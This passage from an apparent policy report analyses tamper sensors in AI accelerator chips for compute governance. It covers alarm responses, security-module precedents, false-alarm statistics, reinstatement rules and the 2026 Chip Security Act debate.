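| Withhold attestation | a gap in the accelerator's record | undeclared computing, and time to reach the keys |
| Reduce performance | a slower accelerator, and perhaps a slower job | some computing, and time to reach the keys |
| Suspend until inspected | a day or more of idle time, and perhaps a stopped job | no computing, but time to work on the package |
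| Erase keys | little if copies exist, a permanent lockout if the identity key is lost | a chip that may still compute but can't sign records |
| Destroy the chip | the whole package | almost nothing, if the chip is destroyed in time |

Logging works only if the report reaches staff, and an attacker can cut the network cable. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any that stop sending it. Network faults would then also cause false alarms, so staff should wait for several missed signals before acting.

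If the accelerator only has to prove its past use, withholding an attestation (a signed statement of the chip's condition) is enough as a response to an alarm. But if the signing key stays in the package, an attacker who reaches it can forge the missing attestations.

Slowing an accelerator after an alarm can disrupt work more than stopping it completely. In a synchronous training job, a GPU running at a tenth of its speed would slow all the others until the operator removed it. Reducing performance makes sense only for accelerators that work alone or in small groups.

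Suspension has to be hard to undo. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small "security blocks" into each chip, each controlling an essential operation. A block starts with a usage allowance of zero and issues a random number. An outside authoriser signs a licence for that number to raise the allowance, and each operation lowers it by one. The block stops the operation it controls when the allowance is zero. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100's transistors.

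Petrie designed the blocks mainly to prevent theft and unauthorised use, but also suggests that a voltage-glitch detector could reset the allowance. A tamper mesh could do the same, and the authoriser would then decide when to issue a new licence. The design adds a new cause of lockouts, because healthy chips stop if licences don't arrive. Petrie proposes making licences valid for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection.

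Erasing keys doesn't stop a chip from computing unless it needs them, for instance to decrypt its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single employee could leak that firmware and unlock every tampered device. They describe three ways to destroy the chip itself:

- **Overvoltage.** Capacitors charged during normal operation discharge into critical circuits. Manufacturers could add them to existing designs.
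- **Antifuses.** A high voltage permanently connects thousands or millions of tiny links, and the chip no longer works. The designers have to build these in from the start.
- **Nanothermite.** A small electrical pulse ignites a reactive layer on the chip, and the heat destroys it. This is the most experimental option.

A PUF offers a compromise between suspending the chip and erasing its keys. The circuit can delete the working copy of the key and later derive it again from an intact mesh. After an alarm caused by heat or electrical noise, the chip would then need only a restart, but a drilled hole would usually make the key unrecoverable. A cracked mesh wire would still cause a permanent lockout if the circuit also requires every wire to be whole.

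### What security modules do after an alarm

Makers of HSMs respond to tamper alarms in very different ways, and IBM's response is among the harshest. In the installation manual for the 4769 card, IBM (2021) warns that an accident that triggers a tamper sensor has the same permanent result as an attack, because the card erases the key that proves it is genuine.

Thales's Luna modules treat overheating as a tamper event and halt, according to Thales's *Tamper Events*. By default, the stored keys survive, and the module's security officer has to clear the alarm before it can resume work. Customers can choose a stricter setting that deletes the module's contents after any tamper event, or turn off both protections so that it only issues a warning, which Thales advises against. Mild overheating produces a warning that clears itself.

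Entrust's *Physical Security* describes two nShield cards that erase their unprotected secrets after an abnormal temperature or voltage, or when a sensor fails. The customer then has to investigate, and may restart the card after finding a harmless cause if the customer's own security policy allows it. If nobody can find the cause, the customer has to destroy the card or return it for destruction.

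| Module | After serious overheating | After battery failure |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | permanently inoperable | permanently inoperable |
| Thales Luna | halted until an officer clears it | contents deleted, restored from a backup |
| Entrust nShield Solo XC | secrets erased, restart allowed if the cause is harmless | secrets erased when mains power returns |

Routine maintenance can also set off an alarm. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* encourages customers to clean the air filter on the company's network appliance, but opening the fan panel behind the filter registers as tampering. On Entrust's nShield Connect appliance, vibration doesn't trigger the chassis sensors, and neither does replacing the fans or a power supply. An accelerator's sensors need to tolerate cooling-plate changes in the same way, because technicians will have to make them.

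The Thales and Entrust methods rely on the owner's staff to clear an alarm honestly, which is reasonable for an HSM because its owner wants to protect its own keys. It isn't reasonable for chip governance, where the accelerator's owner may be the attacker. Accelerators could use the same reversible responses as these HSMs, but someone other than the owner would have to approve the restart.

### Operating, storage and shipping limits

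Customers have to be very careful with a module that can destroy itself, as IBM's published limits show. IBM's *PCI-X Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4764, 4806; CCIN 4764)* lists the limits for an earlier card.

| | IBM 4764 (earlier) | IBM 4769 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating | 10 to 40 °C, 8–80% humidity | 5 to 40 °C, 8–85% humidity |
| Storage | 1 to 60 °C, 5–80% humidity | 1 to 60 °C, 5–80% humidity |
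| Shipping | −15 to 60 °C, 5–100% humidity | −34 to 60 °C, 5–100% humidity |

The operating limits apply to the air around the card, not to its chips. They are easy to meet because the 4769 draws at most about 23 watts, roughly a fiftieth of what a 1,200-watt accelerator draws.

A 4769 card at the lower shipping limit of −34 °C could be one degree from permanent lockout, given the three-degree tolerance in the card's security policy (IBM, 2023).

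IBM shipped the 4764 in a thermally insulated box with gel packs, and still recommends gel packs for the 4769. Customers should store the packs at room temperature beforehand so that they slow the card's cooling or heating in transit. IBM advises the same packing if the card might travel in an aircraft's hold or sit in a parked car. Gel packs are practical for a small card but much harder to use for a rack that weighs more than a tonne. Accelerator manufacturers would do better to choose a sensor that tolerates cold air freight, or to arm permanent responses only after shipping the packages.

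### Battery failure

A battery-powered monitor can lock out a device that nobody has touched. If the battery runs down while the device has no other power, the monitor can no longer detect an attack, so many designs treat a low voltage as tampering.

IBM's 4769 has two lithium coin cells and issues a warning below 2.75 volts. The installation manual calls the batteries dead below 2.0 volts, but the security policy says the card destroys its keys at about 2.4 volts. An operator who relied on the lower figure could replace the batteries too late and lose the card.

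Replacing the batteries is risky too. On the 4769, a technician has to power the card through a USB cable while changing them, and a loose cable can erase the keys. On the 4764, a short circuit from a metal tool or conductive surface could also erase them. Entrust puts the backup batteries of one nShield appliance in a replaceable fan tray, and its *Physical security of the HSM* says a low battery doesn't affect the unit while it has mains power.

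Sealed batteries can limit the life of the whole device. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, protects that system's master key with hardware security modules (HSMs). Its 2015 *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* described replacing them because their batteries were typically built in and could not be replaced individually. ICANN kept two duplicate HSMs at each of two sites, so one failure would not lose the key. A Luna module that ICANN (2024) discussed for the same job avoids the problem by using its battery only to run a clock.

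In an accelerator, the battery would have to sit outside the package, because soldering heats the package to as much as 260 °C and IBM warns against heating its lithium cells above 100 °C. A battery on the board would power the monitor through solder joints, which can crack after repeated heating. A cracked joint would look like a dead battery the next time the rack lost power.

The battery also limits how much power the monitor can use. A coin cell of the type IBM uses holds roughly 0.95 ampere-hours, enough to supply 22 microamperes for five years. A measuring circuit that drew one milliampere would drain it in 40 days. A working accelerator can draw on the rack's power instead, but a spare in a storeroom has only its battery. Operators who keep spares to shorten repairs therefore need to power or check them regularly, or they may find them locked when they need them.

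### False alarms in HSMs and payment terminals

Makers and suppliers acknowledge false alarms, but public figures on how often they happen seem hard to find. The makers may not have reliable figures either. Adyen's *Tampered*, a payments company's support page, treats every tamper message on a payment terminal as a security breach and tells the customer to replace the device. A maker that counts replacements without finding the cause of each alarm can't tell accidents from attacks.

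The known causes of false alarms are ordinary. *Best practice to maintain the performance of your Adyen terminals* (O'Shea) lists cleaning among the common accidental triggers. Eftpos Central, a terminal supplier, adds drops, pressure on the casing, extreme environments and failed components, and notes that a dropped terminal can look undamaged. *Tamper detection system* (Hafemann and Wade, 2018), a patent assigned to the payments company Square, describes using data from a device's surroundings to recognise accidental triggers.

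Recovery from a tamper alarm can be slow. For a locked payment terminal, WizarPOS's *Learning Tampered Events* tells customers to contact the manufacturer and provide a file from the device. MyTime's *Ingenico* says repairs to Ingenico terminals typically take four to six weeks, which is close to the 30 days assumed earlier for replacing an accelerator.

Even a good count of these events would be only a rough guide for accelerators, because shop staff drop and clean terminals every day, while accelerators stay bolted into racks but run far hotter.

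### Investigating an alarm

Investigators should first collect any evidence that could be lost in a restart or repair. They should open or remove the package only if the logs don't show whether the alarm was false.

#### Preserving the logs

The first step is to save the raw sensor readings from before and after the alarm. A tamper event on a Luna module resets the hardware, so the module can't report the cause until someone reboots it. Its usual status commands then show only the latest event, which could hide an earlier, more important one.

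IBM's older 4765 card is a better model. According to its security policy (IBM, 2012), the card records the type of tamper event in registers the host computer can read. After erasing its secrets, it switches to diagnostic firmware that helps engineers analyse the failure. With earlier cards, engineers had to take the module apart, which destroyed traces of what had happened.

An accelerator that erases its signing key can't sign a log afterwards. It should therefore sign its tamper-sensor readings every minute or so during normal operation and send them to a separate server. Any readings taken after the last signature would be unsigned, but investigators could check whether they plausibly continue the signed record.

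#### Comparing temperature, power and nearby accelerators

Next, investigators can compare the sensor readings with temperature, power draw, coolant flow, battery voltage and maintenance records. If the mesh reading rose with temperature and returned to normal as the package cooled, drift is the likely cause. If several packages in the same tray shifted together, investigators should look first at the coolant or power supply.

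A sensor shift that coincides with a temperature change doesn't rule out tampering. An attacker could heat a package to disguise a change in its mesh, or wait for a real coolant failure. Investigators should check that the size and location of the shift, as well as its timing, match the temperature change.

#### Looking for the same fault in a production lot

A manufacturing fault should affect related packages. Suppose a fleet of 100,000 comes from 100 lots of 1,000, and false alarms of this kind occur at 0.01 per cent a year. Each lot would have 0.1 alarms a year on average. If the alarms were independent, the chance of three or more in a year would be about 1 in 6,500 for a given lot and about 1 in 65 for at least one of the 100 lots. Three alarms in one lot within a year would be good evidence of a shared cause, especially if the mesh broke in the same place each time.

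The shared cause could also be an attack on the whole lot, for example during shipping. An attacker who learned of a fault could choose packages from the affected lot, so investigators still need to inspect some of them.

#### X-ray and acoustic imaging

X-rays can show drilled holes, displaced wires and some cracked solder joints. Acoustic imaging sends ultrasound into the package and records echoes from gaps, so it is better at finding layers that have peeled apart. Either method can miss a crack a few micrometres wide, because dense copper and solder can hide it from X-rays and a gap near the surface can block the ultrasound. The manufacturer can improve both tests by storing images of each package when it leaves the factory.

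Investigators have to know which sensors are still armed before they image a package. IBM's 4769 has no X-ray tamper sensor, but *Building a high-performance, programmable secure coprocessor* (Smith and Weingart, 1999) describes an earlier IBM design that erased its secrets if it detected significant ionising radiation. An X-ray could permanently lock a suspended module of that design. Acoustic imaging usually requires water, so technicians may need to dry the package before using it again.

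Smith and Weingart, who helped design IBM's module, called the problem of telling an untampered, erased card from a tampered one "basically unsolvable". They feared that a skilled attacker could open a device, modify it and reassemble it well enough to fool trained analysts. If the device has already erased its secrets, the attacker can see and copy everything left in it.

If a package can still derive its original PUF key from its mesh after an alarm, the investigator has evidence against tampering, and an attacker can't fake that evidence just by making the package look right. This is a strong reason not to erase every secret when an alarm goes off. Error correction can hide a small repaired hole, though, so the investigator should also check the individual readings.

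#### Reinstating, re-enrolling or retiring the package

| Finding | Decision |
|---|---|
| Readings have returned to normal and the logs explain the shift | reinstate |
| A fault outside the package caused the alarm, and the mesh still gives its key | repair the fault, then reinstate |
| Readings have shifted for good, but evenly and with no visible damage | re-enrol, after comparison with the factory record |
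| A mesh wire has broken through wear | retire, because the mesh no longer protects the package |
| Investigators find signs of intrusion | retire, and inspect other packages at the site |
| Investigators find no cause | retire, unless the original key and readings are intact |

The number of accelerators the operator loses depends largely on how it handles unexplained alarms. The limits set earlier allow 50 reversible lockouts and 10 permanent ones a year in a fleet of 100,000. If every permanent loss began as a reversible lockout, the operator could retire at most one in five of the locked accelerators. Entrust's rule is to destroy a module whenever nobody can find the cause of an alarm, which would break this limit if more than a fifth of alarms remained unexplained.

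The limit for reversible lockouts assumes that the operator can clear them within a day. Investigators therefore need to settle most cases from logs and a remote key check, because sending a package to a laboratory for imaging would leave it idle for weeks.

### Who may reinstate an accelerator

The manufacturer has the best records and equipment for clearing an accelerator after an alarm, but it may not want to do so. Smith and Weingart note that parties able to detect tampering may be reluctant to accept liability for a wrong all-clear. The manufacturer also has a commercial interest in refusing, because it can sell a replacement, and in agreeing, because it can please a large customer.

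IBM's experience with reviving cards is discouraging. Smith and Weingart designed a procedure for cards that had erased their secrets by accident, for example after cold storage or a mistake with the batteries. A trusted authority would check secrets stored elsewhere in the card, which would then receive a new certificate stating that it had been revived. But a determined attacker could take a card apart, extract those secrets and use them to build a fake. IBM's support team decided not to offer the procedure, and later cards left it out, so they no longer had to store secrets for revival.

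Marking a reinstated accelerator's certificate is still a good idea. Anyone relying on the accelerator could see its history and refuse it for the most sensitive work. The operator would keep most of the accelerator's value, and a mistaken reinstatement would do less harm.

A corrupt or coerced official could reinstate accelerators that someone had tampered with, or an authority could refuse to reinstate healthy ones to punish their owner or extract payment. Thieves who stole the authorisation keys could also reinstate tampered accelerators. In his off-switch proposal, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys, and giving different batches of chips different keys to limit the damage from a theft. He also recommends keeping backups of the keys in several places, because all the chips would stop for good if someone destroyed every copy.

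Requiring more approvals to reinstate an accelerator makes it harder for dishonest parties to return a tampered one to service but easier for them to block a healthy one. If $k$ of $n$ parties must agree, $k$ dishonest parties can reinstate a tampered accelerator, and $n - k + 1$ can block a healthy one. With three approvals out of five, either abuse takes three parties. With four out of five, wrongful reinstatement takes four parties, but two can block any accelerator.

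The reinstatement command should also clear only one alarm on one accelerator, without turning off the sensor or changing its threshold. Each approval should go into a record that all parties can read, and a package that keeps raising alarms should need a physical inspection. Otherwise, an attacker could make small disturbances, get a remote reinstatement each time and gradually learn what the sensor misses.

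### The case for permanent disablement

Petrie and Aarne distinguish between covert and overt attackers. A covert attacker wants to break the rules unnoticed, so evidence of tampering is a deterrent. An overt attacker, such as a state that has abandoned an agreement, doesn't care about being caught. If its accelerators only suspend themselves, it can keep them, refuse inspections and look for a way to restart them. Petrie and Aarne therefore call for permanent disablement when a promise concerns future use.

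Destroying the package also makes it expensive to learn how to attack, because the attacker loses a package with each failed attempt, whereas a package that suspends itself may allow many attempts. The response can't wait for an investigation, because by then the attacker may have disabled it. Smith and Weingart similarly argue that a device can't easily wait to see whether an attack succeeds before erasing its keys, so some accidental erasures are probably inevitable.

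Permanent disablement makes every false alarm a total loss. A chip can't be restored after an overvoltage or a thermite charge, even if an investigation shows within an hour that the cause was a failed coolant pump. If that failure triggered 1,000 packages, the operator would lose about $70 million of hardware, whereas with suspension it would lose mainly working time. Petrie and Aarne also suggest letting any sensor in a distributed network trigger the response on its own, so that an attacker can't defeat it at one point. This makes the enclosure harder to attack, but the false-alarm rates of all the sensors add together.

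The two positions are easier to reconcile if different alarms have different consequences. Heat, a low battery, a failed sensor or a single broken wire should suspend the accelerator and delete its working keys. Only evidence that normal use is very unlikely to produce, such as several wires breaking in both layers of a mesh within seconds, should trigger its destruction. An attacker who knew the rule would try to avoid triggering destruction, so a suspended accelerator still has to withstand a long attack.

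Petrie's security blocks could provide that resistance. An attacker would have to disable most of the thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them, and many chip-editing tools are too coarse for the most advanced chips. If the blocks work as intended, a suspended accelerator would be of little use even to an owner who kept it for years, and the case for destroying it would be much weaker. But so far they are only a design, and nobody has published an attack test on a chip that contains them. Until someone does, there is good reason to require destruction, at least for the clearest signs of intrusion, under an agreement that has to hold against an openly hostile state, but not under one that only has to expose cheating.

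## What false alarms do to the credibility of chip governance

Real attacks on accelerator packages are probably rare, so most tamper alarms will be false even if the sensors meet the limits set earlier. Those limits allow a fleet of 100,000 accelerators 50 reversible lockouts a year. If that fleet has one real attack a year, fewer than 2 alarms in 100 are real. Inspectors who treat every alarm as proof of cheating will mostly accuse honest owners, but they can't dismiss every alarm as a malfunction without missing the attack.

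### What one alarm proves

Suppose a fleet has 100 false alarms a year and one real attack, which the sensors have a 95 per cent chance of detecting. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 100} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Detecting more attacks would hardly help. Even if the sensors caught every attack, only 1 per cent of alarms would still be real. Stefan Axelsson, a computer scientist, showed in 2000 that software for detecting computer intrusions has the same weakness. When attacks are rare, how much anyone can conclude from an alarm depends largely on the false-alarm rate.

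Reducing false alarms and adding a second check independent of the sensor both help a great deal. In the table, the second check is assumed to confirm 90 per cent of real attacks and 1 per cent of false alarms.

| False alarms a year | Share of alarms that are real | Share of confirmed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9% | 46% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 63% |
| 10 | 8.7% | 90% |
| 1 | 49% | 99% |

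The second check wrongly clears a tenth of the real attacks, so the chance of catching an attack falls from 95 to about 86 per cent.

The confirming check must also be independent. Reading the same mesh again while the package is still hot would mostly repeat the error. If a check wrongly confirmed 10 per cent of false alarms instead of 1 per cent, only 8 per cent of the confirmed alarms in the first row would be real. Door records and camera footage don't depend on heat, but the owner usually controls them, and the owner may be the attacker. Evidence the owner can't control, such as a key that the package can still derive from its intact mesh, is stronger.

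One attack a year is only an assumption. About one alarm in 1,000 would be real if attacks came once a decade, but if an owner attacked 50 packages in one year, nearly a third of that year's alarms would be real. An alarm therefore deserves more weight at a site whose owner has just refused an inspection than at one with a clean record.

### Ignored alarms and disabled sensors

With 10 million governed accelerators, a lockout rate of 0.05 per cent a year would produce about 14 lockouts a day. If each took an inspector two working days, about 45 full-time inspectors could handle them. An agreement could fund that many inspectors, but they would spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

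American police have long dealt with false alarms. Rana Sampson's guide for police departments, *False Burglar Alarms*, says 94 to 98 per cent of burglar alarms are false. Salt Lake City's police responded in 2000 by no longer attending most burglar alarms until someone at the scene had verified them. This second check is a sensible way to use scarce officers, but it would be risky for accelerators if the verifier worked for the owner.

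Hospitals show the danger of disabling alarms. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported in 2013 that it had recorded 98 alarm-related incidents in three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. The causes included alarms that staff had switched off or turned down. But a hospital monitor may sound many times a day, while an operator with 1,000 accelerators would have one lockout every two years at the limit. Operators are more likely to turn against the sensors after a single event that locks many machines at once. They couldn't switch the sensors off, as customers can with some security modules, so they would put pressure on the manufacturer or lawmakers.

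If a seal on a container of nuclear material fails, the International Atomic Energy Agency can measure the material again to find out whether any is missing. When a chip's tamper sensor goes off, an inspector can't check in this way whether someone has copied the chip's cryptographic key, because copying leaves the original in place.

### Blaming age and wear

False alarms also give a violator an excuse. An operator with 10,000 accelerators and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent a year should expect five false alarms a year. If it also tampers with three packages and sets off an alarm on each, the total is likely to be about eight. An honest operator would have eight or more in about 13 per cent of years, so the number of alarms is weak evidence of cheating.

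At a tenth of that rate, an honest operator would average one false alarm every two years. Three or more in a single year would happen by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so inspectors would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

Blaming an alarm on ageing becomes more plausible as packages get older, because cracked wires become more common. A violator could wait until the fourth or fifth year to tamper. Inspectors can test the claim if they know how often packages of the same age and production lot raise alarms elsewhere. If the usual rate is 0.05 per cent and one operator reports 0.5 per cent, ageing alone is a poor explanation. A hotter data centre might explain the difference, but inspectors could check this against temperature records.

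This is the most serious consequence for an agreement that relies on catching cheats. It follows from the arithmetic even if everyone is patient and sensible.

### Suspicions of sabotage

A state that depends on foreign accelerators may suspect their maker even when nothing has failed. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A coolant failure that locked 1,000 accelerators during a diplomatic crisis would be much harder to explain, especially if only a foreign authority could unlock them.

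No such incident is publicly known, so we can only guess how a government would react. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes Beijing's hostile response when American lawmakers moved to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. That dispute was over export controls and offers little direct evidence about tamper sensors. But a government that already regards American chip policy as hostile would probably not accept Washington's word that a lockout was an accident.

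The buyer's country might accept evidence it holds itself, such as copies of the sensor readings and coolant records. It could also be one of the parties that approve reinstatement. A sensor that responds only to physical conditions, with no remote command to trigger it, would give the country less to suspect, but its engineers would need to inspect the design to confirm that no such command existed.

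### Ungoverned chips

Lockouts cost too little to give buyers much reason to choose chips without sensors. Even if interruptions to large jobs were expensive, a fleet that met both limits would lose at most about 0.5 per cent of its yearly cost. A buyer would lose more by switching to an ungoverned chip that was 10 per cent less cost-effective.

Smuggling suggests that buyers care more about performance than about the risk of lockout. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports location checks on chips, cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of controlled Nvidia chips into China in three months of 2025. It also cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Both cases concern buyers who couldn't get the chips legally. They wanted the best hardware enough to accept the legal risk, so a small risk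 of lockout is unlikely to drive many buyers away.

Fear of foreign control is a better reason to switch chips than false alarms are. A defence ministry might accept slower domestic chips to avoid any chance of a foreign lockout, even if the sensors rarely gave false alarms. Chips made before sensors became compulsory could also sell at a premium, particularly to buyers who planned to break the rules.

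### The dispute over controls in chips

Nvidia has publicly opposed building kill switches or backdoors into its GPUs. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the GPUs had neither, and argued that such features would be single points of failure for hackers to exploit. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s with built-in government access.

Part of the objection to remote kill switches also applies to a tamper sensor that disables its own package, because attackers could trigger it deliberately. A hacker who gained control of a data centre's cooling could overheat thousands of packages and make their sensors lock them. A saboteur with a few minutes' access could bend or heat a package to the same effect. A sensor prone to false alarms is easier to abuse this way, so reducing false alarms also improves security.

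In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the chip-tracking mandates then before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they put nothing in writing. Nvidia didn't respond when the magazine asked for confirmation.

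Supporters of on-chip controls start from the limits of ordinary enforcement. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that mechanisms on the chip could enforce export rules without secret surveillance, and that many chips already have some of the necessary features. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research institute, examined two such mechanisms in 2024. One would stop a chip from working unless its owner renewed a licence. The other would restrict high-speed connections to a fixed group of chips, so that a buyer couldn't combine small purchases into a large cluster. Chips with these limits might qualify for export where unrestricted ones would not.

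Petrie and Aarne go further. Their flexible guarantees would let rival states and companies prove claims to one another, which export rules alone can't do. This is a strong argument for having some mechanism, but it isn't evidence that the mechanism's sensors would be reliable. The group making the case is also small, and Aarne worked on both the CNAS report and the flexible-guarantee proposal, so the two are not independent endorsements.

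#### Location tracking and tamper sensing

Most of this dispute in 2026 is about the location of chips. Foster's account supports the claim that chips can be tracked, but it isn't evidence about whether a mesh can survive in a hot package.

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November the company said it would require non-American neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI computing) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and assesses their location from server data and communication delays. That weakens the claim that tracking is untested, but tamper sensing in large accelerators has no comparable record.

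Location checks also fail differently from tamper sensors. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in optical fibre covers that distance and returns in about a third of a millisecond, so a small network delay can spoil a measurement. But a delay can only make a chip look further away than it is, so a slow reply leaves the location unconfirmed without proving that the chip has moved. The checker can then ask again within seconds, whereas repeating a tamper test won't repair a cracked mesh wire.

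Tamper sensors and location checks can work together. Someone could extract the key that identifies a chip and use it in another device to answer the location checks. A tamper sensor protecting the key would make this harder, but its false alarms would then look like failures of the location checks too.

### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The Chip Security Act, the bill at the centre of the dispute, aims to stop advanced chips from reaching prohibited destinations. The version introduced in 2025 would have required exported chips to have location verification within 180 days of the law taking effect, as the text on congress.wiki shows. It would also have required export licence holders to report credible information that someone had tampered with a chip, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

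Under that reporting duty, a single sensor alarm shouldn't count as credible information by itself if fewer than 2 per cent of alarms are real, as in the arithmetic above. An alarm that a second check confirms probably should count.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions and criticises its deadlines and predictable inspections. The bill would require exported chips to have, within one year, a mechanism that "enables reliable verification" of whether anyone had diverted them, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic audits of the buyer's site would count.

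This version doesn't require tamper sensors, since an audit could satisfy it. A tamper sensor alone probably wouldn't meet the requirement, because it doesn't detect where a chip is. The main requirement also doesn't define "reliable" with a number, so the Commerce Department would have to decide how many false alarms or missed diversions were acceptable.

A 28 June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the department's final rule require a report whenever a chip security mechanism fails to give its confirmation. Without a second check, such a rule could overwhelm the department. If a million exported chips each answered one check a day and 0.01 per cent of the checks failed for ordinary reasons, officials would receive 100 reports a day.

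In July, senators planned to add the act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, according to the Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). They planned to include it with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. In early December, AFP's *US Congress eyes tightened chip controls after Nvidia scandal* (2026) described outrage in both parties at revelations that China had obtained Nvidia chips in violation of export controls.

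Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding all three bills on 3 December. He was the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Faisal describes the Chip Security Act at that stage as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, which again leaves out tamper sensors.

House Republicans published the defence bill dated 8 December. RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, reports that it would cap shipments of certain chips to China at half the volume sold to customers in the United States, and would bar licences to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries of concern. RIA Novosti doesn't mention the provisions on chip security mechanisms, and their final wording could differ from earlier drafts. The measure was still a bill on 9 December, though Congress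 has passed a defence authorisation every year for more than half a century.

Foster plans to go further in 2027. Newsroom America reports that he wants to require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which a system would verify before a chip could connect. A mistake in that system could stop a healthy accelerator, so such a bill would need the reliability standard that the March version lacks.

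### Published error rates and independent tests

A false-alarm rate that only the manufacturer knows can't settle a dispute between an inspector and an owner. Manufacturers should publish the expected rate for each year of service before they sell the accelerators, and compare it with the actual rate every year. An owner that tampered with its accelerators and blamed ageing would then have to explain why its packages aged faster than everyone else's.

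The published figures should list unexplained alarms separately. If the manufacturer counted them all as attacks, its false-alarm rate would look very low, and if it counted them all as false, it could hide failures to investigate.

Publishing a yearly alarm total would reveal little about a sensor's thresholds or mesh layout. Makers of secure hardware will object that disclosure helps attackers, which is a good reason to keep those details secret, but not the total. Detection rates are more sensitive, because an attacker could choose the method that the sensor misses most often. An independent laboratory could publish whether the sensor passed and give the detailed results only to the parties to an agreement.

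The laboratory must test for false alarms and missed attacks with the same sensor settings. Otherwise, a manufacturer could submit a tolerant sensor for one test and a sensitive one for the other. The laboratory should also buy its samples at random from normal stock. At $70,000 each, the 231 packages in the margin test described earlier would cost about $16 million. A rival state that distrusted the laboratory could afford to repeat the test itself.

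### Compensation for spurious lockouts

Compensation would give honest owners a reason to report alarms and hand over locked packages. At the limits set earlier, losses from both kinds of lockout total about $40–180 per accelerator per year if every lockout interrupts a very large job. A levy of that size could cover all these losses and would be small compared with the roughly $36,000 a year it costs to own and run an accelerator.

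A manufacturer that pays for every false alarm has a reason to improve its sensors, but also a reason to raise their thresholds so far that they miss attacks. If the authority that investigates alarms pays for the false ones instead, it saves money by ruling that they were real. A shared fund, financed by the levy and run by neither the manufacturers nor the authority, would avoid both problems, though manufacturers with poor records should pay more into it.

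The fund also needs a rule for unexplained alarms. Owners can rarely prove that nobody touched a package, so requiring proof would leave many honest owners unpaid. The fund could instead pay whenever investigators find no sign of intrusion, provided the owner gives up the package and its records. Some violators would collect money for accelerators they had attacked, but investigators could examine the evidence. The fund should pay an accelerator's current value, not its original price, to discourage owners from setting off alarms to get rid of old hardware.

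### Starting with tamper evidence alone

Governments could begin with sensors that record an alarm or withhold a signed statement without stopping the accelerator. By Petrie and Aarne's reasoning, that is enough to support claims about past use, so the sensors could be of some use to an agreement immediately. This stage would also add data from more owners and older packages to the record from silent pilots.

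Most alarms would still be false, and a violator could still blame ageing, but inspectors could take weeks over a difficult case without leaving an accelerator idle.

The rule for moving to lockouts should be public from the start. It could use the pilot-fleet threshold for permanent lockouts and restart the count after each change to the sensor or its software. Without such a rule, operators could delay lockouts indefinitely by asking for more data, and a government under political pressure could impose them too early.

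Designers must also decide whether the first accelerators should contain the circuits for disabling them. If they do, governments could turn on lockouts later without replacing hardware, but buyers would have to trust that nobody would use the circuits before the agreed date. Leaving the circuits out would remove most of the suspicion of sabotage, but governments would have to wait several years for new chips to replace the old ones before they could use lockouts.
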